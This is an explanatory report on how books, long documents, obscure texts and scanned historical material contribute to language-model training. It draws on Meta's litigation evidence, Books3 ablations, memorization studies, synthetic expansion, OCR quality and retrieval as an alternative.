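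Choosing topics at random doesn't solve the problem either. Kang and colleagues started their synthetic textbooks from keywords picked at random from web pages, and their prompts asked for text aimed at several kinds of reader. Models trained only on those textbooks still had clearly higher loss than models trained on unfiltered web pages.

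## What books and other long documents add

The experiments described so far mostly used short texts, both human-written and synthetic. In a book, one story or argument can run for hundreds of pages. If models learn something from that continuity, a token from a book may be more useful for training than a token from a web page, and rephrasing web pages won't make up the difference.

### What a long text can teach

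Long documents give a model practice at using information from many pages earlier. Suppose that on page 20 of a detective novel the housekeeper hides a letter in the piano, and on page 120 the inspector announces that the letter is in the piano. A model given only page 120 might assign "piano" a probability of 1%, because letters are more often in desks and drawers. Its loss on that word would be 4.61. Given page 20 as well, it might assign 90%, for a loss of 0.11. Because training reduces loss, it strengthens the model's use of page 20 to predict the word on page 120. A textbook that defines a term in chapter 1 and uses it in chapter 9 provides similar practice. A 500-word web page is too short to provide it.

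Most words in a novel depend on the sentence or paragraph around them, so a model could get much better at following a plot while its average loss fell only slightly.

Meta's expert gave a similar explanation in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where thirteen authors sued the company for training its Llama models on pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim in June 2025, mainly because the authors had no evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), books are "especially valuable" because they help a model work with more text at once. The expert called them "long but consistent", meaning that a book keeps one style and a coherent structure throughout. Chhabria also found plenty of evidence that training on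 books makes models more creative and better at writing long texts, though he cited exhibits and gave no measurements.

He also reasoned that a whole book trains a model better than half a book. That is probably true, but a whole book also contains twice as much text. To test whether a document's length itself matters, a researcher would have to compare one whole book with the first halves of two similar books.

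### What cutting a book removes

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. During training, a developer cuts longer documents to fit the window, and the model can't use anything in one piece to predict a word in another. If two passages are g tokens apart and the window is W tokens long, the chance that a randomly placed cut leaves them in the same piece is 1 − g/W, or zero if g is larger than W. For a 900-page book of 530,000 tokens, or about 590 tokens a page, the formula gives these figures.

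| Window, in tokens | Pages in one piece | Passages 10 pages apart stay together | Passages 100 pages apart stay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 7 | never | never |
| 8,192 | 14 | 28% | never |
| 32,768 | 56 | 82% | never |
| 131,072 | 220 | 96% | 55% |

With a window of 4,096 tokens, the model gets no practice in connecting the piano on page 120 with the one on page 20. It still learns from the book's vocabulary, facts and well-edited sentences, because cutting the book into windows leaves these mostly intact. The table gives only the share of long connections that survive cutting, and these may be only a small part of what a book teaches.

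Long windows require a lot of computation because a standard model compares each token with every earlier token in the window. A window of 131,072 tokens is 32 times as long as one of 4,096 and needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons, or 32 times as many per token. To limit this computation, a developer can train a model on short pieces first and then extend its window in a shorter stage with longer texts.

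Training with a long context window also requires suitable text. If a developer fills the window with thirty unrelated web pages, nothing on the first page helps the model predict the thirtieth.

### Meta's tests with pirated books

Meta measured what books contribute to its models, and some of the results became public in the lawsuit. In October 2022 the company downloaded more than two million works of fiction from LibGen, a pirate library, to find out whether they were useful as training data. According to the *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Meta planned to measure how performance changed with the amount of book text and then decide which licenses to buy.

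*Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (newscontroller, 2025), a repost of a Business Insider article, describes the internal document that reports these gains. In two ablations, Meta replaced part of Llama's training text with books from LibGen and trained the model again. One test used fiction together with books on science and technology, and the other used fiction alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the article gives a gain of 4.5% for the broader selection and 6% for fiction alone. On SIQA, which tests understanding of everyday social situations, the gain was as high as 5.5%. Because these figures come from a news account of the document, the approximate size of the gains, roughly 5%, is more reliable than the assignment of each figure to a particular test.

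Replacing text is a better design than adding it, because extra text of any kind would probably improve a model. The result suggests that these books helped more per token than the text they replaced, at least on these tests. But the article does not say how much text Meta replaced, how large the models were or whether it repeated the runs. It also equates the 5% gain with nearly 800 more correct answers out of BoolQ's 15,942 questions, which is right only if the gain is in percentage points. If Meta meant 5% of a score of 70, the gain was 3.5 points, or about 560 questions.

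The article explains the BoolQ result with a question about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, said that a model could be sure of the answer only if Tolkien's books were in its training data. That is doubtful, because BoolQ supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question. A model that does better on BoolQ may instead have improved at reading comprehension. Fiction could plausibly help with reading comprehension, and also with SIQA, because novels often show people reacting to one another.

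Another internal Meta note, about tests of LibGen fiction that finished in December 2022, concluded that "the upside from using these is negligible" while the legal limits were significant. This is hard to reconcile with a gain of 6% from fiction alone. The note and the article may describe different experiments, with different models or amounts of text. Or the note's writer may have thought that a few percent on some tests was too little to justify the legal trouble. The authors' lawyers quoted the note to show that Meta had copied millions of books without training a Llama model on that copy, so they had no reason to explain the discrepancy.

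Meta soon changed its mind and, in spring 2023, decided to train on LibGen after the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses. Meta then checked publishers' catalogues against LibGen and dropped one possible deal because LibGen already had about 90% of the books. In a June 2024 strategy document, Meta set a goal of licensing 10% to 20% of Llama 4's training text, including news as well as books.

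These decisions are better evidence that Meta came to value books than the December note is, but they don't establish how much it valued them. Pirated books cost the company almost nothing, so even a small gain could have seemed worthwhile. The authors' lawyers wrote that the piracy only made Meta's models "marginally better relative to some of its competitors", but it helped their case to argue that Meta could have managed without the piracy.

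Better measurements probably exist. The authors' lawyers cite a 100-page digest of Meta's nearly continuous tests on pirated collections between March 2024 and February 2025. The Business Insider article also mentions a Meta engineer who reported more than 100 ablations during the development of Llama 4 and earlier models. Vincent suggested that AI companies keep such results private because a published figure would help writers and publishers ask for payment.

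### One book and a million books

Meta argued in a court filing, *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), that any one book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution" to a model. The company was trying to show that a market for licensing books like the plaintiffs' could not form.

Llama 4 Scout trained on about 40 trillion tokens, and a book of 100,000 words would be about one part in 300 million of that. If a million new books lower a large model's loss by about 0.0001, as the corrected scaling law predicts, one book lowers it by about a ten-billionth. No experiment could detect a change that small, because reordering the same training text changes the loss by far more.

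Millions of tiny contributions can still add up to a difference a developer would notice. Books also overlap in what they teach, so adding up the results of testing them one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a thousand novels each contain a lie that is revealed many chapters later, and a model needs about a hundred of them to learn how such plots work. Each novel would be worth zero by this test because removing it alone changes nothing, even though removing all thousand would remove the skill. Meta's claim about one book is therefore consistent with its effort to collect millions.

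The same arithmetic affects how developers buy books. Meta says some of its talks with publishers failed because the publisher had too few titles for a deal to be useful, lacked the rights, or asked for too much money. The authors' lawyers replied that publishers can license many authors' books together, so the value of one book is the wrong measure. Chhabria didn't settle this dispute, because he ruled that authors have no legal right to control the market for licensing books as training data.

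The overlap argument fails for a fact that appears in only one book, such as the date of the flood in the parish history. If a developer removes that book from the training data, the model never learns the date, although its average loss stays the same. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested leading models on individual books to study this kind of recall.

### Training with and without Books3

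That study used books from inside and outside Books3, a collection of pirated books once common in public training sets. Its removal from the internet after copyright complaints let researchers compare models trained with and without it. *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for two methods of extending the context window of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters and a 4,096-token window.

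The first method, YaRN, rescales the numbers that encode each token's position, so that the model can handle positions beyond its original window. The second, CEPE, uses a small additional model to process the earlier text in chunks and pass the result to the main model. Both need further training on a mixture of texts. The table compares models trained on mixtures with and without Books3. It gives their perplexity, where lower is better, on 32,000-token passages from arXiv scientific papers, old Project Gutenberg books (PG19) and mathematical text (ProofPile).

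| Test text | YaRN with Books3 | YaRN without | CEPE with Books3 | CEPE without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 2.34 | 2.57 | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Old books | 6.32 | 7.14 | 6.66 | 6.80 |
| Mathematical text | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.26 | 2.45 |

Perplexity was higher without Books3 in every row and in all 21 comparisons across the different lengths. The improvement on scientific and mathematical text is the most interesting result, because Books3 consists of published books rather than papers or proofs. Han and colleagues suggest that Books3 helps because its books are by expert writers and are well structured, logically sound and low in noise.

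Their figures also allow a rough test of whether the books help because they are long. If so, the gap should be small on short passages and larger on long ones. Averaged over the three test sets, leaving out Books3 raised perplexity by these amounts.

| Length of test passage | YaRN | CEPE |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 8,000 tokens | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| 32,000 tokens | 10.6% | 5.9% |
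| 128,000 tokens | ran out of memory | 3.7% |

Most of the gap is already there at 4,000 tokens, or about seven pages. It grows slightly with length for YaRN and shows no steady trend for CEPE. This pattern is better explained by a benefit from well-edited writing than by a benefit from long documents. The row for the longest length is the least reliable because it uses only 10 passages per test set, while the shorter lengths use 1,000.

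The sizes of these gaps are uncertain too. Han and colleagues marked CEPE's results without Books3 as their own reproduction from public code. They didn't mark the results with Books3 that way, so the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. YaRN's perplexity on mathematical text at 32,000 tokens is 2.63 in this comparison but 2.47 in the paper's main results, which also exclude Books3. Using 2.47 would shrink the gap from 9% to 2.5%.

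The base model may also have already learned much of what it could learn from Books3. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta trained Llama 1 and 2 on data that included Books3 and Project Gutenberg. The comparison therefore measures what Books3 adds during a short later stage of training, mostly on books the model had already trained on. A model that had never trained on them might gain much more. The mixture without Books3 also still included Project Gutenberg books, which could explain why CEPE lost so little on old books.

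A better model design can partly make up for missing books. Han and colleagues built SharedLLM, a system in which the first few layers of a model compress earlier text and the full model uses the compressed version. Trained without Books3, it had a perplexity of 6.72 on old books at 32,000 tokens (lower is better), almost matching the 6.66 of CEPE, a system trained with Books3. It also trailed CEPE on arXiv papers, at 2.46 against 2.34.

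### The mix for long contexts

Developers extend a model's context window by training it on a mixture of texts, not just books. Han and colleagues used a small sample of an open collection called RedPajama. Llama also has to write code, answer questions and hold conversations, and a Meta witness told the court that a model trained only on social media posts would do badly at programming.

| Source | Share of training text |
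|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 67% |
| C4, a filtered set of web pages | 15% |
| Books, without Books3 | 4.5% |
| Code from GitHub | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% |
| arXiv papers | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 2% |

Web pages make up 82% of the mixture, and books and code together make up 9%. Llama 1 and 2 had a similar emphasis on the web, with about two-thirds of their text from Common Crawl. Code is useful for training long context windows because a program may define a function and call it thousands of lines later, and the call fails if it uses the wrong name or number of arguments. These connections are more exact than those in a novel, and a developer can find them automatically.

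The shorter texts help to preserve what the model could already do, but here they did not preserve all of it. At 4,000 tokens, all three extended models trained without Books3 had higher perplexity than the original Llama 2 on every test set. Among the models trained with Books3, YaRN had lower perplexity than the original on old books (6.15 against 6.49), and CEPE had lower perplexity on mathematical text (2.22 against 2.28).

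Even the books in this mixture gave the models little practice connecting distant parts of a text. Han and colleagues cut every document to 8,192 tokens, or about 14 pages. If they kept only the beginning, a 900-page book lost more than 98% of its text. SharedLLM still processed passages of 128,000 tokens without a sharp rise in perplexity, so a model can learn to accept very long input without training on anything that long.

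A model can learn to accept long input more easily than it can learn to follow a story through it. Han and colleagues trained an instruction-following version of SharedLLM on examples of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, 76% of which were shorter than 4,000. They also added 200 examples from another model's long-context training set to teach the model to find small details, an addition they call decisive. They then tested it on tasks from InfiniteBench, whose texts run to more than 100,000 tokens.

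| Model | Finding a number in a long text | Multiple-choice questions about a novel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.85 | 22.79 |
| Llama 2 with SharedLLM | 82.79 | 33.65 |
| Llama 3 | 49.85 | 24.17 |
| Llama 3 with SharedLLM | 97.31 | 36.99 |

The models became very good at finding a number but remained poor at questions about novels, where guessing among four answers would score about 25%. Short examples were evidently enough to teach them to find a number. Answering questions about novels might require training on whole books, but these are small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may do better without any change in the training text. No one has published a version of this test that varies only whether the model trained on whole books or on pieces of them.

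The makers of leading models disclose much less about their training mixtures. Meta says only that Llama 4 was trained on a mix of public data, licensed data and information from Meta's own products, and gives no figure for books.

### Long documents written by models

If long human texts are scarce, a developer can try to make long synthetic ones, most simply by joining short texts. If ten web pages about the same river are placed one after another, the first can help a model predict the tenth, because names and dates will recur. But most of these connections are repetitions. Nothing on the tenth page depends on an argument that began on the first, whereas a later page of a book might.

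Another method is to hide a piece of information in filler. Han and colleagues trained a version of SharedLLM to find a passkey in a long stretch of meaningless text. As the text grew longer, its accuracy fell less than that of the systems they compared it with, though each result was averaged over only ten examples. A program can easily generate any number of such texts, and the answer is always known. These texts teach a model to look something up, the skill that the small models above had already nearly mastered.

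Writing a whole book is harder. The rewriting methods that NVIDIA and Moonshot use work on one segment at a time, so they can't add new connections between chapters. A model writing from a plan could. For example, a developer might ask for a mystery in which twenty details from the early chapters become important at least a hundred pages later. Such a book would contain far more long-range connections than most novels do.

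Mistakes in such a book could do more harm than mistakes in a short text. If the letter is in the piano on page 20 and in a desk on page 120, a model that used page 20 to predict "piano" would get a high loss. Enough errors like this would train it to ignore what happened a hundred pages earlier. The developer would have to check each book for consistency, perhaps by having a second model list the facts in every chapter and compare them. Code is easier to check, since a program that contradicts itself will often fail when it runs.

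A model's ability to write a long story also comes partly from human books. Emily Bender, a linguist who testified for the authors, said that a model can produce text resembling literary fiction only if its training data includes enough literary fiction. Chhabria also found that books help models write at length. A synthetic novel may therefore pass on skills that the model that wrote it learned from human novels, much as a rewritten web page does. A developer would then need fewer new books but would still need the existing ones.

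## What rare and obscure text adds

Meta's experiments and the Books3 comparison tested whole collections, without separating bestsellers from forgotten monographs. An obscure book might give a model facts found nowhere else, widen its vocabulary and range of styles, or improve its general ability. Researchers have tested the gain in factual knowledge most directly.

### What a model keeps from an obscure book

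Jia and Nagaraj tested models on 12,916 books, 6,349 of them from Books3, with a task called name cloze, in which the model has to fill in the one name hidden in a short passage. In a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, somebody "pulled his feet up onto the branch", and the right answer is Grover. The passage doesn't reveal the name, so a model that answers correctly has probably learned it from the book or from other text that quotes or describes the book.

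Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because pirates may prefer titles that people also discuss online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore estimated the effect of inclusion using only the differences in inclusion that publication year explains. Almost 80% of Books3 dates from 2000 to 2019, and 14% from 2013 and 2014 alone, probably because the pirate library behind it was most active around then. Their estimate would be too high if models knew books from those years better for another reason, such as developers using other pirate libraries with a similar mix of years.

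A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21% to 23% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The gain was 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no detectable gain. These are relative gains, so a 21% gain would take a model from 20 correct names in 100 to about 24. The gain was larger for less popular books, as measured by Goodreads reviews. A model already learns a good deal about a popular book from reviews, summaries and quotations, so the full text adds less.

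The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to calling this a gain in performance. Earlier researchers had used the same task to detect memorization, and he sees no reason why a model that fills in names from novels should be a better translator or summarizer. He is right about general ability, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow. But when a fact appears in only one book, memorizing it is the benefit in question, and the study is good evidence that models learn something from the text of a little-read book that they don't learn from other text. It is unclear how useful that is. A model may produce "Grover" when given the original sentence and still fail a question about the plot, and a person who asks about a flood in one parish won't have the original sentence to give it.

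### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

Models recall much more of famous books than of obscure ones. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) cut books into overlapping 100-token passages, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50. The table shows the share of each book that the model would reproduce this way at least half the time.

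| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 43.26% | 0.12% |

An earlier version of the study reported 42% and 0.13% for Llama 3.1, and Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* uses those figures. The test is strict, since a 50% chance of getting all 50 tokens right requires an average probability of 98.6% per token. With a threshold of 1% instead of 50%, the figures for Llama 3.1 are 90.89% and 0.38%.

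*Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* were both in Books3, and Meta trained both models on it. *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, isn't obscure compared with the books that bulk buyers have been ordering. Between the two models, Meta increased its training text from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. Recall of *Harry Potter* rose tenfold, while recall of *Sandman Slim* hardly changed. Understanding AI suggests that Meta may have trained on Books3 several times, or added fan forums and reviews that quote popular books. Extra passes over Books3 should have improved recall of both novels, so copies and quotations elsewhere seem the better explanation. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the study, sees a reason to doubt that quotations explain it, since they would cluster around a few famous passages and the model can reproduce nearly half of *Harry Potter*.

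Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, compared recall with popularity for 32 books from Project Gutenberg. Recall had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of Goodreads ratings, so popularity accounts for about a quarter of the variation. In a closer look at nine of the books, Llama 3.1 scored in the same low range on *Rosin the Beau*, which has two ratings, as on two books that Project Gutenberg added after the model's training data ended. But *The First Book of Adam and Eve*, with 344 ratings, was in the high group with *Peter Pan*, which has 362,694. Religious websites have probably copied the former many times. The number of copies online may therefore matter more than the number of readers, although Ma and colleagues could not tell whether *Rosin the Beau* was in the training text.

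Exact recall understates what a model knows, because a model can learn who wins a battle without learning the sentence that describes it. For very obscure works, though, a model may not know even the general outline. Source Library's *Did the AI Read This?* (2026) estimates from a random sample of 1,000 that about 43% of the library's 16,871 scanned volumes, which are mostly old and in many languages, are new to AI models and about 21% are already familiar. The estimate is based mainly on whether a work has English translations, and partly on two small models' answers when asked about each book. A developer may well have trained on a Latin scan that nobody has translated, so the 43% could be too high.

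The library also asked one of those models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to quote the opening of an alchemical treatise that Cornelius Drebbel published in 1621. It produced 680 characters of plausible Latin, none of it Drebbel's. The other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replied that it didn't know. So when a model lacks knowledge of an obscure book, it can either give no answer or give a confident false one.

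### Turning one mention into hundreds

A single pass over a book changes a model's parameters only slightly, and training on trillions of other tokens then pushes them in other directions. Training strengthens a fact each time it recurs, but the date of a flood in one parish doesn't recur. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model has to train on hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. Karpathy has remarked that models can memorize a random string after one or two passes, but continuing a string is easier than answering a question in different words. Suppose a parish history has the sentence "The worst flood in Ashby came in 1794." A model trained on it may complete the sentence correctly but fail when someone asks what happened in Ashby in 1794, since models often don't learn a relation in the reverse direction.

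Yang, Band and colleagues tried to fix this by writing the missing statements. They took 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, averaging about 5,000 tokens each. Together they came to 1.3 million tokens, about as much as ten ordinary books. The researchers wanted Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already pretrained, to answer questions about these texts without access to them while answering. Training it further on the originals helped little. Training on repeated rephrasings worked better at first, but each new batch soon helped less because the rephrasings were too much alike.

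Their own method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo receives a text and lists the important people, places, things and ideas in it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo receives the text again with two or three items from the list, and writes a passage about how they are related in that text.

For the parish history, the list might include the river, the mill, the vicar and the flood. One passage would cover the flood and the mill, another the flood and the vicar, and another all three. Twenty items make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a short text can produce many passages, many of which describe the flood from different angles.

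The method turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, or 350 for every original token. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on the result and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions. Each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Training on all 455 million tokens improved accuracy by 80% as much as letting the model consult the texts while answering would have.

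This is the clearest case of synthetic text making rare human text useful. GPT-4 Turbo could write passages about these works only because the works were in its prompt, and Llama 3 learned little from the works until GPT-4 Turbo had written the passages. For this purpose, a developer needs both the rare works and synthetic text about them.

The method would be hard to apply to a whole library. At 350 to one, a million ordinary books would yield about 47 trillion tokens, more than the 40 trillion Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout. A developer could stop several doublings earlier and lose only part of the gain, or use the method only on selected books. It's also unclear how much a model would retain if the passages were scattered through a long pretraining run, because here they came at the end, with little other text that could make the model forget them.

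### New words and old styles

Pashto has about 60 million speakers but little text online, so a few thousand documents can make a visible difference. *PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) assembled 1.25 billion words of Pashto from 39 sources. One source, a set of 16,867 PDFs of books and reports, made up only 0.6% of the documents. It supplied 2.2 million word types (distinct written forms) that appeared in no other source, or 35% of all the word types in the collection.

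The contrast is less extreme than it sounds, because the PDFs are long and make up 6.5% of the words. Some of the new types are probably scanning errors, since each misread word can count as a new type. Rahman then left out one group of sources at a time and briefly continued training XLM-R, an older model that fills in hidden words, on the rest. Four of the six groups show the pattern (lower perplexity is better).

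| Group left out | Share of documents | Word types lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 52% | 30.1% | 6.58 |
| Wikipedia | 0.7% | 1.3% | 6.41 |
| PDF books and reports | 0.6% | 35.1% | 6.38 |
| News radio | 36% | 0.9% | 6.20 |

Leaving out web pages did the most harm. Leaving out the PDFs did slightly less harm than leaving out Wikipedia, which had supplied hardly any new words. A word that appears once in a billion is very unlikely to appear in the test, so a model can miss millions of such words with little effect on its average. The test documents also came from the same collection, which is mostly web pages and news, so the test favors groups that resemble those documents.

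Rahman concludes that small and varied sources are worth more than their size suggests. The vocabulary figures support this, and so does a test of finding names in Pashto sentences, where removing Wikipedia gave the worst of the six scores. But that score comes from a single run with 100 training sentences, and such runs vary a lot. The PDFs' extra words did not help cover the names in that test, because the rest of the collection already contained 99.5% of those names.

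Style can be measured separately from vocabulary. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, which learned mainly from modern text, and with talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

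For one test, Luo and colleagues selected everyday scenes from HellaSwag, such as cooking and fishing, that would have made sense long ago, and had Claude rewrite many of them in the prose of about 1800.

| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |

The modern models lost 7 and 12 points when only the style changed, from modern to old wording. TypewriterLM gained about 4, while talkie's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. On the modern wording, talkie trailed Qwen3-4B by 15 points, but on the old wording it came within two. Old text evidently teaches a model to handle old prose, which would help a historian, but these results give no sign that it helps with modern writing such as email.

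### Newspapers, pamphlets and court records

People printed newspapers, pamphlets and notices for immediate use and threw most of them away. These texts probably contain facts that never reached a book, such as the price of coal in one town or the names of people a flood made homeless. Some collections used to train historical models contain almost none of this material. Books supply more than 99% of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, for example. Proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supply 39 million, and pamphlets only about 80,000, less than one ordinary book. Luo and colleagues did not test different mixtures, so the pamphlets' contribution is unknown.

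Newspapers exist in much larger amounts, but their text is difficult to extract. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes how Harvard and the Boston Public Library extracted it from the 1.47 million pages they released. A small model first finds the separate articles, advertisements and notices on each page, about 56 on average. Two OCR programs then convert each piece to text, and other models sort the pieces by type, subject and reading order. The process produced 16.3 billion tokens, or about 11,000 a page. Using a leading commercial model for the OCR would have cost an estimated $250,000 to $800,000, or 17 to 54 cents a page, so the team ran a model with 3 billion parameters on its own machines for a fraction of that.

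Some ordinary books are useful because their regular structure lets a developer pair a request with a reply, such as the name of a dish with its recipe. Levine and colleagues wanted to teach talkie to follow instructions without using modern conversations, so they began with cookbooks, etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias.

### What scanning errors cost

Levine and colleagues also measured how scanning errors affect training. One scanned page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, has "everytliinff" instead of "everything". Models trained on conventional OCR output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computing. Simple rules for removing junk characters raised this to about 70%. If the 30% figure carries over to the value of the text, a million badly scanned old books would be worth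 about as much as 300,000 clean ones.

The number of errors varies greatly between collections. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) estimates that 1.57% of 3.1 billion words of scanned Polish from before 1918 are corrupted. A program counted words with signs of damage, such as a digit in the middle or no vowels, and the researchers subtracted the rate it found in clean transcriptions. The method misses errors that produce normal-looking words, so the true share is higher.

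OCR makes many more errors on eighteenth-century Russian print. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, got 21.55% of characters wrong. At that rate, about 30% of five-letter words would come out intact if errors fell at random. A model the researchers tuned on 495 pages from the same collection got 1.83% wrong, which would leave about 91% intact. Tuning can therefore prevent many of these errors, but someone has to prepare examples for each style of type.

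Newer OCR models make fewer errors, but the errors are harder to notice. In the Boston newspapers, Tesseract turned part of a damaged advertisement into "Ste age Revs s may he found". The phrase was predictable enough for a newer model to restore it to "Storage-Rooms may be found". But if the last digit of a flood's year is smudged, knowing English doesn't help recover it, and the model may print a wrong year that looks plausible. Levine and colleagues found that such models also inserted modern facts into old texts.

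These problems mainly affect the text most likely to contain unique facts. A parish newspaper from 1850 lacks the clean type and simple layout that should make a 2010 paperback scan well.

### Old text and general ability

Levine and colleagues compared old text with the web by training a twin of talkie on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average in standard tests. About half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that a person in 1930 could not have understood, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. When Luo and colleagues ran the complete, original HellaSwag test, talkie scored 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%.

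Old books and periodicals had mostly passed through an editor, so if editing were enough to make better training text, talkie should have done better. Scanning errors and unfamiliar subjects may have hidden any advantage. The comparison is also harsher than the choice developers actually face, which is whether to add old text to a modern collection. Meta's ablations and the Books3 comparison are closer to that choice, but neither separated obscure titles from well-known ones. There is so far no good evidence that obscurity itself improves general ability, and no clear reason to expect it, since a model can learn grammar or reasoning just as well from a book that millions have read.

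Some ability carries over from old text to new tasks. One prompt gave talkie a few examples of Python code and a function that shifts each letter of a message by five places. The model had to write the function that reverses the shift, and did so correctly by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs from the models trained on old text were about this simple, and their twins did far better.

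Training on old books also doesn't make a model reliable about history. Luo and colleagues asked models about events from before each model's cutoff, choosing events that a modern Gemini model could date and explain. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for 6.2% of them, and talkie did so for 34.5%. Talkie scored only 2.9% before it was trained to answer questions, so a model can hold information that it can't yet produce on request. These events were important enough for a Wikipedia timeline, so a model must be much less likely to answer correctly about a flood in one parish.

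Both teams warn that their models may produce offensive text, because the writing reflects the attitudes of its time. The writing also contains claims that are no longer true. An atlas from 1910 shows Austria-Hungary, and a medical handbook from that time may recommend a harmful treatment. In a modern collection, newer text will usually outweigh such claims. But an obscure book may be the only one on its subject, which makes it valuable but also makes its mistakes hard to detect and leaves a model with no other text to correct them.

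Labeling each text with its date should help a model treat an old claim as old, but library dates can be wrong. When TypewriterLM turned out to have learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a volume that the catalog had dated by the start of its series, which was before 1913.

### Looking it up instead

A developer can also leave obscure books out of the training text and use retrieval, in which a program searches the books for passages related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. One copy of the parish history is then enough for the model to quote it. The user can check the source, and a librarian can correct a misread date without retraining the model.

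Retrieval also takes less computing than training for a text that few people ask about. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as processing one in a prompt, and EntiGraph turns each original token into 350 synthetic ones. Training therefore saves computing only after about 1,050 questions, compared with putting the whole text in the prompt each time, and few parish histories will ever get that many. The number is higher still if the developer counts the computing used to write the synthetic passages or retrieves a few pages instead of the whole text.

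Retrieval also improved accuracy more in the experiment with 265 texts, where training on a 350-fold synthetic expansion achieved only 80% of the gain from having the texts available. But the two methods worked well together. When Yang, Band and colleagues allowed retrieval, the model trained on synthetic passages did better than the original Llama 3 with the same access. For a heavily used collection, such as a company's manuals or the standard works in a small field, a developer might reasonably pay for both.

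Retrieval depends on a successful search, and scanning errors interfere with that too. Cargnelutti and colleagues note that the extracted text of many newspaper collections is good enough only for a loose keyword search that leads a person to the page image. Errors also affect a model once the right page is found. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that text-only models searching for Latin passages in eighteenth-century books lost more than 14 points when they worked from uncorrected OCR text, and fell behind the best model that worked from the page images. A search is also limited by the question behind it. If twenty parish histories each record a flood in the same week, a user who asks about one parish won't learn of the other nineteen, but a model that had learned all twenty dates might connect them. No experiment described here tested whether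 models do this with facts from obscure books.

The legal position also differs. Alsup's ruling relied partly on Anthropic keeping its scans inside the company, which a service that shows passages to users would not do. According to Understanding AI, Google defended its book search partly on the grounds that it never returned more than a short excerpt, so a retrieval system with similar limits might be safe. Someone would still have to find a copy of the parish history and scan it.
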